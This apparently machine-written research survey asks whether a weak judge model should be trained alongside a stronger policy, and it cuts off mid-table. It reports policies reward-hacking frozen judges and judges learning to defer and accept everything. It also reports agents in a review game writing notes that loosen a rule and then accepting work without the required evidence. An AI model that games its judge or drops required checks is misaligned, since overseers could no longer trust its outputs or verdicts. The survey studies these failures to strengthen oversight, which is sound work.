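# Training a weaker overseer alongside a stronger model

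## The parts of an oversight scheme and how they are trained

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to give an AI system accurate training feedback when people can no longer check all of its work. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a search for training protocols that use the growing abilities of AI to help humans supply that feedback, even to systems more capable than the humans themselves. Several of these protocols make a weaker model the judge of a stronger one. A developer who uses one of them has to decide whether to keep training the judge while the stronger model learns, and on what data.

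A company might use a large model to write code and a small model to review it. The large model receives a task, such as fixing a fault in a payment system, and returns a code change with a paragraph explaining why the change is right. The small model accepts or rejects it. Every week the company trains the large model to produce changes like those the reviewer accepted, and trains the reviewer to match the company's records of which changes were good more closely.

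The large model here is the *policy*, the model that trains on the reward its outputs earn. An *overseer* is whoever supplies the reward, which can be a person, a model, or a person helped by models. A *judge* is a model that oversees by giving verdicts, and in the cases that matter here it is usually weaker than the policy. *Co-training* means updating the judge and the policy during the same training process, each on data the other helped produce, as the company does every week.

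### Learning from verdicts

Reinforcement learning from a judge's verdicts repeats a cycle of four steps. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes them for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm. The policy produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and the judge scores each output. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Finally, it adjusts the policy's weights to make above-average outputs more likely and below-average outputs less likely.

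So an update needs some outputs to score higher than others. If the reviewer accepts all eight attempts at the payment fix, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that task. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system of this type, notes this problem for prompts the policy always gets right. It samples extra prompts and discards those on which every output was right or every output was wrong. The policy also learns nothing from a task if a judge gives every output the same score for any other reason.

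Scores that differ only slightly are nearly as bad. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training slows as the variance of the rewards across the policy's likely outputs shrinks. A reward model (a model trained on people's preferences to score outputs) can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still make training extremely slow if it gives the likely ones similar scores.

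Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare the answer with a key or run the code against tests. But a program can't check much of what a developer wants. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post from Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that should write code that is maintainable and passes its tests. People could judge maintainability, but a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and human reviewers cannot keep up. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to provide the reward for the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. The judge is then almost by definition weaker than the model it judges, since the newest model is the one in training.

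The stronger model may overtake its overseer only during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge a larger model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

### Advice, the judge's own check and the reward gap

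*Advice* is anything the policy gives the judge that bears on the verdict, such as an answer, an explanation or a critique. The reviewer in the example receives a code change and an argument for it. Its *own check* is any evidence it has about the change that doesn't depend on trusting the policy. It might run the code on a case it wrote itself, or work out a fix before reading the policy's. *Deference* means giving the verdict the advice recommends, regardless of what the judge's own check shows. Since the policy submits every change as correct, a reviewer that always defers accepts every change.

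To find out which changes were good, the company also needs *independent labels*, records of which outputs were right that are obtained without relying on the policy or on a judge it has advised. A senior engineer can produce one by testing a change without reading the explanation, but not by skimming the explanation and agreeing with it.

The *reward gap* measures how much the verdicts favour right work. It is the chance that the judge accepts a right output minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one:

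gap = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

Suppose the reviewer gives the correct verdict on 70% of right changes and 70% of wrong ones. It then accepts 70% of the right changes and 30% of the wrong ones, so its gap is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A perfect judge has a gap of 1. At a gap of zero, right and wrong changes are equally likely to be rewarded, so the judge does not constrain the model. Below zero, the judge rewards wrong changes more often than right ones.

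Statisticians know this quantity as Youden's index, J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Rad and colleagues show how it enters the training cycle. After the algorithm has normalised the scores, the average advantage of a right output over a wrong one is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the policy's changes are right, the 70% reviewer accepts half of all changes, σ is 0.5, and the advantage is 0.8. A perfect judge would give 2.0 on the same changes. Writing p for the share of outputs that are wrong and η for the learning rate, Rad and colleagues arrive at

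dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

The sign of the right-hand side depends only on J. When J is positive, the share of wrong outputs falls, and a noisier judge only slows the fall. When J is zero the share drifts, and when J is negative it grows. In a test of this prediction, a three-billion-parameter model was trained to write Python while its rewards were corrupted at chosen rates. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

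The equation treats the judge's errors as random. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of faulty verifiers in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, because a policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on some feature of the output. The kind of error matters even when errors are random. The survey reports that the final score in the Python experiment was 20.8 with clean rewards. At the same gap of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances.

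Accuracy can rank reviewers in the opposite order from the gap. If 90% of the policy's changes are right, a reviewer that accepts everything is correct 90% of the time but has a gap of zero. The 70% reviewer is wrong three times as often, but only its verdicts can provide a useful training signal for the policy.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) compares two judges with very different gaps between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. A Gemma-3-12B model answered 256 grade-school mathematics problems and got 24% of them right. When it judged its own answers with each answer in view, before any training on its verdicts, it accepted 65%. Even if it accepted every right answer, it must also have accepted at least 54% of the wrong ones, so its gap was at most 0.46. A second model, which solved each problem before seeing the proposed answer and then compared the two, accepted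 25% of the answers overall and only about one in 200 of the wrong ones. The judges were different models, so solving the problem first may not explain the whole difference, but the second model clearly had its own means of checking answers and used it.

A reward gap depends on both the judge and the policy because it is an average over the policy's outputs, so it can change when either model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

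### Four ways to treat the judge

The simplest option is a *frozen judge*, which keeps the same weights while the policy trains. In the Google DeepMind mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues sample eight verdicts from a frozen judge for each solution and give the policy a reward equal to the fraction that favour the solution, so six acceptances give a reward of 0.75. One reason to freeze the judge is stability. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on language models for chemistry, points out that updating the judge changes how solutions are rewarded during training, which makes it harder to tell what earned the reward and can destabilise training. However, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a frozen judge limits how far the policy can improve, because its verdicts provide no further training signal once the policy has learned every distinction the judge can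 make. A frozen judge is also open to *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns high reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task.

A developer can instead update the judge using independent labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this about once a week at Anthropic, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose the better of two responses. The researchers trained new preference models (their form of judge) on those choices, used the preference models to train new policies, and then had the crowdworkers talk to the new policies. The labels were independent to the extent that the workers judged for themselves and did not simply believe a persuasive response.

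How often to collect new labels and update the reward model is a separate choice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares three schedules. The offline schedule collects every preference label on outputs from the starting policy and fits the reward model once. The periodic schedule collects new labels on the current policy's outputs every 400 batches and refits the reward model. The online schedule adjusts both the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64 prompts. The labels came from a simulator built on a much larger model than the policy. This keeps the labels independent of the policy, but a company training its strongest model has no larger model on which to build such a simulator.

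Labels that the policy influenced are cheaper to collect. In the running example, the company might count a change as good because the reviewer accepted it after reading the policy's explanation. The influence is subtler in J-Zero, where one model sets tasks and another, the solver, answers them. The judge trains on pairs of answers, which Chu and colleagues rank by a fixed rule based on how each answer was produced. The solver's answer ranks above the task-setter's attempt, and an answer assembled from solved sub-tasks ranks above the solver's single attempt. This rule is designed to keep the labels independent of the judge's own scores. But nobody checks whether the higher-ranked answer is actually better, and the policy helped write it. Chu and colleagues report gains through at least ten rounds, so this kind of influence does not by itself stop a judge from being useful.

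In the remaining arrangement, one model plays both roles with *shared weights*, so every update to the policy also updates the judge. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy of 1.5 billion parameters judged its own answers and ended up only marginally behind copies trained with judges of up to 30 billion. The labels can come from outside the model or from the model itself. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trains a model's verdicts on its own work against a strong external judge for safety and a rule-based verifier for mathematics. Other self-rewarding methods use the model's own scores to choose which answers to prefer, and Chu and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the biases the model started with.

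### Consultancy, debate and approval

The training arrangement determines how the judge learns, while the protocol determines what the judge sees when it gives a verdict. Any of the four arrangements can be used with any protocol.

In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer, the judge may question it, and nobody argues the other side. Kenton and colleagues (2024) assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. In their *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. A code reviewer who reads a change and an explanation of it is in much the same position as the judge in open consultancy.

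In *debate*, two models argue against each other before a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues have one debater write a solution and the other criticise it. The critic loses whatever reward the writer gains. The debaters share weights, but the judge is a separate frozen model. After training, the developer keeps only the writer's first answer. The hope is that a critic rewarded for winning will point out errors the judge would have missed.

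*Approval-based oversight* trains the agent on the overseer's opinion of each action rather than on the action's later results. For example, a reviewer would score a proposed edit before anyone ran it, and would keep that score even if the edit later made every test pass.

People disagree on what to do with the weekly-updated reviewer. Opponents of joint training argue that a judge trained to give accurate verdicts on an increasingly reliable policy learns to defer to it, and the reward gap closes. Those who favor updating the judge argue that a policy in training will eventually exploit the errors of any fixed judge. Others favor a fixed order of play, in which the judge commits to a way of checking first and then learns from how the policy responds. They argue that joint training under this order can still produce a judge that checks the policy's work.

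## The case against training them together: an accurate judge learns to defer

The company in the running example trains its reviewer to agree with records of which changes were good. Even if the records are perfect and the large model never tries to mislead anyone, the reviewer can end up accepting every change it receives. Training rewards correct verdicts, and once the large model is right more often than the reviewer's own check, accepting is the verdict most likely to be correct.

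### When the check stops changing the verdict

An example with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Let p be the chance that the policy's output is right (Rad and colleagues use the same letter for the share that is wrong). Let q be the chance that the judge's own check gives the correct result, which for simplicity is the same for right and wrong outputs. Take p = 0.9 and q = 0.7. The check either passes a change or flags it as faulty, which gives four cases:

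| | Check passes the change | Check flags the change |
|---|---|---|
| Change is right | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Change is wrong | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged change is right is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. The flag lowers the chance from 90%, but the change is still far more likely to be right than wrong, so a reviewer that earns reward only for correct verdicts does best to accept it. Changes that pass the check are right about 95% of the time, so the reviewer should accept every change, flagged or not.

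A reviewer that followed its check would have 70% accuracy, as before, and a reward gap of 0.40. Accepting everything raises its accuracy to 90% and cuts the gap to zero. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the reviewer from following its check to accepting everything, and if the company tracks only accuracy, it will see steady improvement.

Before the check, the odds that a change is right are p/(1 − p), here 9 to 1. A flag multiplies those odds by (1 − q)/q, here 3/7, which leaves 27 to 7. The flag should change the verdict only if it brings the odds below even, which requires q > p. If the policy is right less than 30% of the time, even a change that passes a check that is 70% accurate is probably wrong, and the most accurate reviewer rejects everything. So this check affects the best verdict only while the policy is right between 30% and 70% of the time.

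This limits how far joint training can take the policy. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a frozen judge with a gap of 0.40 could slowly take a policy from 50% right to nearly 100%, provided the judge's errors stayed random. A judge that always gave the most accurate verdict would keep that gap only until the policy reached 70%, about the accuracy of the judge's own check. The gap would then drop to zero and the policy would stop improving. A real judge would defer more gradually, since it has to learn from examples how reliable the policy is. Rad and colleagues note that a judge's acceptance rates can drift as the two models evolve together, and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. How the policy changes after the judge defers depends on where the judge's next labels come from.

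Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured what happens to a policy when every output passes. Their model had to state whether an access-control program would allow or block a request, and which features of the request led to that decision. One of their reward functions scored only the decision, which the model already got right. The reward reached its maximum almost at once, and 137 of the 150 training steps carried no learning signal. An exact algorithm separately scored the reasons the model cited. That score went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the measurement error, while training on the exact score raised it to 0.871 on average over two runs. This reward function ignored the reasons by design and did not learn to do so, but a judge that had learned to accept everything would give the policy the same constant score.

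One objection is that a judge can give more than a yes or no. If the reviewer reports the probability that a change is right, it gives 0.95 to changes that pass its check and 0.79 to those it flags. Right changes then score 0.91 on average and wrong ones 0.84, a difference of about 0.06 instead of 0.40. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance. In this example the variance falls by a factor of about 39, so the bound becomes 3.4 times as large.

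GRPO would undo this shrinkage, because it divides the scores by their spread. If only two scores were possible, the policy would receive exactly the same updates as it would from a reviewer that followed its check. But the division would also magnify anything else that shifts the score by a few hundredths, such as the length or tone of an explanation. Graded scores are a serious answer to the argument, but they leave the developer relying on a difference that keeps shrinking as the policy improves. At p = 0.97 the two scores are 0.99 and 0.93.

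A judge that has only partly deferred may still do some good. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests the prediction that wrong outputs do not multiply while the gap is positive, using test suites that accept too much but still separate right code from wrong on average. The share of wrong outputs among those that passed fell in one of the three families it covers and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. A small positive gap may therefore prevent decline without producing much improvement.

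### Better checks and costly checks

A single value of q is too crude, because a reviewer can check some changes much better than others. Suppose the reviewer can recognise small changes with a known expected output, and its check is 95% reliable on them. At p = 0.9, such a change has a 0.045 chance of being right and flagged, and a 0.095 chance of being wrong and flagged. A flagged change is now wrong 68% of the time, so the reviewer should overrule the policy. If a fifth of all changes are of this kind, the reviewer keeps a gap of 0.90 on them and 0.18 overall.

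At p = 0.97, the same two chances are 0.0485 and 0.0285. A flagged change is right 63% of the time, so the reviewer should accept it. The better check postpones deference until the policy is right more than 95% of the time. The postponement may be shorter than this suggests, because changes that are easy to check are often easy to write. If the policy gets 97% of the easily checked changes right and 85% of the others, the reviewer should already defer on all of them, even though the policy is right only 87% of the time overall.

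The reviewer's best protection is a check that rarely flags correct work. If a test catches 30% of wrong changes but flags 1% of correct ones, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 30, so the reviewer should act on it until the policy is right about 97% of the time. If a check never flags correct work, the reviewer should act on every flag, however reliable the policy becomes. A judge that can find proof of an error, such as an input that makes the code crash when it should not, therefore need not learn to defer.

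Checking also takes effort, so even a very able judge may stop doing it. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1, an incorrect one scores 0, and a perfect check lowers the judge's score by c. A judge that checks scores 1 − c, and one that accepts without checking scores p on average. Checking is therefore better only when 1 − p is greater than c. If c is 0.05, the judge should check when p is 0.9, because checking scores 0.95 and accepting scores 0.90. When p rises to 0.97, accepting scores 0.97 and the judge should no longer check. The deduction c could come from a penalty on long reasoning or a limit on the number of tests the judge may run.

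*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out that a check is worthless if it cannot change the verdict, but that even reliable work can deserve a check when errors are severe. If accepting a wrong change is L times as bad as rejecting a right one, a perfect check is worthwhile as long as (1 − p)L is greater than c. With the original 70% check, rejecting flagged changes becomes the better choice once L exceeds about 3.9 at p = 0.9, or about 13.9 at p = 0.97. The company could weight the reviewer's errors in this way, but it would have to keep adjusting the weight as p rises. Training the judge on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs changes the same calculation through the data instead of the reward.

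Chen (2026) found in *Trust Between AI Agents* that several models check less when a partner proves reliable. Four agents in her survival game each know one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to inspect a puzzle and solve it independently. It can also volunteer a full password, which lets the team escape if correct and kills the volunteer if wrong. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three agents were copies of the model under test, and a script played the fourth.

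When the scripted agent was right in every game, four of the six models cut their paid checks by roughly 60–85% compared with copies that had no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. The two smaller models changed less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The models had learned, without any deception in these games, that checking this partner was rarely worth a coin.

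Some of the checking returned after errors. After three reliable games and then two failures, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks in the games where its partner was right. Chen found that models which learned to check less earned more, while the model that kept checking lost in every scenario with failures, almost always because nobody volunteered in time. So checking less was the right choice for these agents' own reward, as the cost calculation predicts. But no agent in the game was learning from another's verdicts. In co-training, when the judge skips a check, the policy also loses its learning signal, and the judge's reward does not include that loss.

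### Agents that learn to accept unseen work

The closest experiment to the derivation is a game in which two agents review each other's work. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduced the game, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses why the agents stop asking for evidence and trains them to keep asking.

In each of ten episodes, two copies of the same model solve separate tasks, such as finding a bug in some code, while their tools log the work. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages, with each message limited to 200 characters, before accepting or rejecting each other's answers. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. A typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, so the complete log never arrives and the rules always require rejection.

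The scoring creates the opposite incentive, because each verdict that matches the truth about the answer earns 10 points. After an episode, both agents see the reward and learn whether their verdicts were correct, and each writes a private note that it carries into later episodes. Their instructions are to maximise total reward while following the rules.

In their first proposition, Luo and colleagues compare the average scores for accepting and rejecting an answer when the agent has no evidence. If the answer is right with probability p, accepting earns 10p points and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting scores higher whenever p is above one half. This is the earlier condition, p greater than q, with q equal to one half because the judge's own check is no better than a coin toss. In this game the answers are right about 87% of the time, so accepting everything earns about 8.7 points per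 verdict, while rejecting everything, as the rules require without evidence, earns about 1.3.

An agent that follows the rules therefore receives feedback in most episodes that its verdict was wrong. The feedback is accurate, because the other agent's answer was usually right. After a few such episodes, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted in the next one. Luo and colleagues report that, across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of Shi and colleagues' ten-episode runs. Both papers call this collusion, but two agents can arrive at it by learning separately from correct feedback, without a secret agreement or an intention to deceive.

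The change is visible in the agents' private notes. Luo and colleagues examined 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, and 98 of them wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that was still rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

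The first proposition also implies that the temptation to accept blindly grows as agents become more competent, since doing so is more rewarding with a more reliable partner. The results for the ten models fit this only loosely. On Luo and colleagues' ten test task sequences, the five models with the best task success (88.5% to 91.5%) accepted without the log in 68% to 83% of episodes. Among the other five, the rate ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Models evidently also differ in how consistently they follow a rule.

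However, the two agents are equals and the message limit prevents them from checking, so the game does not show a weak judge giving up a check on a stronger model. A second version comes closer because the complete log can be sent. Untrained Qwen agents still received a verbatim copy for only 100 of 200 verdicts, and they accepted in 95 of the other 100 cases. Some of those logs had arrived nearly complete or in a different format, but under a looser test of completeness, agents still accepted without the log in 35% of all verdicts.

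### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

An obvious repair is to punish agents for accepting wrong work. In Luo and colleagues' second proposition, accepting earns +1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, where λ is an extra penalty for the harm. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is right and +1 if it is wrong. An agent without evidence still does better to accept unless

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

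The penalty has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87, about 63 at p = 0.97, and 196 at p = 0.99. Any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small as the agents improve. The developer would have to keep estimating p, which varies between tasks and changes during training. A very large penalty also makes the reward depend heavily on rare errors.

Luo and colleagues instead reward a verdict according to the evidence behind it. If the complete log arrived, a correct verdict earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. If it did not, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work is right. Their third proposition follows directly from these rewards. Without the log, rejecting is better at every value of p. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting without evidence, so an agent that can obtain the log should not reject everything. A program decides whether the log arrived by cutting it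 into stretches of 50 characters and checking whether at least 99% of them appear word for word in the messages.

They used this reward to train a small set of added weights for Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each. The agents still saw the original points and feedback during play, and only the weight updates used the new reward. The updates also credited each step with the result it controlled. For example, a note received the reward of the agent's next verdict, and the steps that solved the agent's own task received credit for a right answer. This last part mattered because the same weights do the work and review it. When Luo and colleagues left it out, task success after four updates was 80.8% instead of 86.7%, and both agents accepted without the log in 25.0% of episodes instead of 8.3%.

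On ten new task sequences, training reduced the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log from 65.0% to 1.0%, and the share of individual verdicts that did so from 72.5% to 5.5%. Task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agents accepted without the log in only 8.5% of verdicts. They also kept following the rule when Luo and colleagues reworded it or changed the message limit.

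Compared with untrained agents, the trained agents received more than three times as much feedback that they were wrong, because they kept rejecting correct work. After such feedback, untrained agents wrote a note loosening the rule 78% of the time, and accepted work in the next episode after 72% of those notes. Trained agents wrote such a note 32% of the time, and accepted work in the next episode after only 9% of those notes.

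Following the rule does not by itself make an agent good at telling right work from wrong. The rates published by Luo and colleagues are detailed enough to work out the reward gap in both versions of the game:

| Version of the game | Accepts right work | Accepts wrong work | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log cannot arrive, before training | 71% | 81% | −0.10 |
| Log cannot arrive, after training | 6% | 4% | 0.02 |
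| Log can arrive, before training | 97% | 69% | 0.28 |
| Log can arrive, after training | 92% | 54% | 0.39 |

Each row includes only 26 to 28 wrong answers, so the gaps are rough estimates. When the log cannot reach the agents, training moved them from accepting most work to rejecting nearly all of it. This keeps wrong work from being approved, but a policy could learn almost nothing from either set of verdicts. The trained agents provide a useful signal only when evidence is available.

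Even there, the deference argument applies again once the log has arrived. The new reward ensures that agents wait for the log, but it gives them a weaker reason to read it. From that point the reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct, and an agent that accepted every answer without reading the log would be correct about 87% of the time. Before training, the agents accepted 92 answers with the complete log in hand, and 11 of those (12%) were wrong. Since 13% of all answers were wrong, the log seems to have helped them very little. After training, 7 of the 108 answers they accepted with the complete log (6%) were wrong.

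The method also needs a program that can confirm the evidence arrived. Luo and colleagues say that a rule such as approving code only after its tests pass would qualify, but a rule would not if assessing its evidence takes judgement. The company could withhold the reward when its reviewer accepts a change without running the tests. It could not write a similar rule for qualities like maintainability, which are the reason it needed a judge.

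### Memory and weights

The agents in the verification game changed their behaviour through memory, while their weights stayed the same from the first episode to the tenth. Co-training, however, changes the judge's weights. Luo and colleagues argue that training on outcomes would produce the same habit through weight changes, but they support this with their propositions rather than a training run.

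Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, shows that the habit depends on memory. He took 45 pairs of agents, built on three models, that had begun to accept each other's work without the log, then resumed each pair from that point under different conditions. Erasing both agents' memory ended the habit in every pair. Announcing that the reward had stopped had much less effect, with pairs still accepting each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model.

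Cahyono also tried deducting 10 points for each acceptance without the log, which meant that accepting could not earn more than rejecting for any value of p. The pairs still accepted in 66%, 100% and 98% of the next four episodes. The reward had started the habit, since pairs that never received a reward did not develop it, but the agents' record of past episodes was enough to sustain it.

When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the same agents accepted it in 0, 0 and 2 out of 45 cases. They could still check, and they did so as soon as the log could reach them. If training has taught a judge to accept work, the habit is in its weights and can't be removed by erasing a memory, so the judge may not recover as easily.

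There is some evidence that training can build this kind of reliance into a model's weights. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trains models to identify the most reliable of four peers from their track records. Two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, improved steadily during training. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they picked the right peer 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A judge needs this skill to defer, because it has to learn that the policy is more reliable than its own check.

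*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that came to accept nearly everything as training changed its weights, a failure the paper calls always-yes collapse. One model both answered prompts and judged whether its answers met each requirement. After 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Unlike the judge in the deference argument, which is rewarded for being correct, this model was rewarded for scoring well by its own judgments, so it could earn more reward by judging its answers more leniently.

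Dash and colleagues included training for accuracy in their remedy. They trained the model's verdicts on examples with known labels and on recent answers that it had labelled itself, and they penalised it for approving parts of answers that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. This does not contradict the deference argument, because the set of known labels was fixed and the share of right answers in it did not rise as the policy improved. The argument predicts that if all the labelled examples had come from the latest policy, the same accuracy training would have begun to favour accepting every answer once the policy was right more often than the model's own check.

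## The case for updating the judge: a fixed judge is exploited

If a company stops training its judge, the judge keeps its mistakes, and every week the policy trains on verdicts that contain them. A company worried about deference could still choose to freeze the judge, because a frozen judge cannot learn that the policy is usually right and so keeps following its own check.

Suppose the reviewer accepts 70% of right changes and 30% of wrong ones, as before, but is worse at catching some wrong changes than others. One wrong change in eight silences an error message instead of fixing the fault. The reviewer accepts all of these but only 20% of other wrong changes, which averages to 30%. Training makes accepted changes more likely, so silenced errors become a larger share of the policy's mistakes. Once they make up five in eight, the reviewer accepts 70% of wrong changes, and its reward gap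 has fallen from 0.40 to zero. The reviewer's weights have not changed, and the policy may be wrong as often as it was at the start.

The equation of Rad and colleagues does not cover this case, because these errors are not random.

### Errors a policy can find

Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable when it depends on something the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce. One arithmetic experiment in their survey added such errors to a reliable checker. With the original checker, the policy ended at 85.6% accuracy. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy never took up a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy produced it before training.

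A frozen judge therefore fails only if the policy comes across its errors. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

Most judges have subtler faults than a magic word. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and a frozen judge decided which items an answer met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models also graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not count toward the reward.

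Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly credited rubric items that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

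The weaker judge made the same kinds of mistake throughout. Most often it credited an item that asked for two things when the answer supplied only one. The stronger judge made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. The policy learned to write more of the answers that the weaker judge had misjudged from the start, so it didn't need to find new ways to exploit it.

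A developer could stop training at step 200, but couldn't identify that point from the judge's scores, which peaked at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require another judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it is to produce those answers without the rubric. This difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models scored the policy highest. Stopping there preserves the policy's gains but prevents further improvement.

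### How far a policy can exploit a better judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who also trained a policy against a frozen judge without a critic, hold that the problem worsens once the policy is stronger than the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tests whether the difference in ability matters or only the quality of the judge. He trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics against frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. The 0.5-billion policy started with 33% of held-out problems right, and 150 steps later it stood as follows:

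| Frozen judge | Answers accepted, start → end | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% |

The two smallest judges ended up accepting almost everything, as a deferential reviewer would. The reward gap can close because the judge starts to defer or because the outputs change to exploit the judge.

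The wrong answers that passed were mostly fluent. In one that the seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, the larger policy correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge gained more than four percentage points in accuracy at any checkpoint. Wang repeated the training with rewards from the answer key, and the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so it could have learned from better verdicts. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within measurement error, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence against that judge.

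Wang measured the depth of hacking as the rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers, relative to the largest possible rise. Depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and −0.30 with the judge's lead in ability over the policy. Only the first correlation was clearly different from zero. In one comparison chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was exploited 3.5 times sooner, although a larger lead would be expected to delay exploitation.

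Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and none includes a policy far ahead of its judge. In eleven, the judge was at least as large as the policy, and in the twelfth, a smaller judge solved about as many problems as its policy. The experiment does show that a judge much larger than the policy can still fail. The choice of judge also matters a great deal, since depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

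### More judges, and a judge that answers first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* examines a model that judges its own answers. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B answered 128 grade-school problems four times each, under instructions that suppressed its reasoning and held its accuracy near 20%. The same model then graded the answers without a reference. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. As an audit, the study checked for exact matches with the known answers, which were hidden from the model both when it answered and when it judged.

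On 1,319 test problems, the share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When training rewarded exact matches instead, accuracy rose by three points without this inflation, so the problem came from the judge's verdicts, not the training algorithm.

Because one model played both roles, its judging could have become more lenient during training. A frozen copy of the original model rules this out as the whole explanation. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. Judges that had supplied no reward also came to accept more wrong answers:

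| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Reward gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
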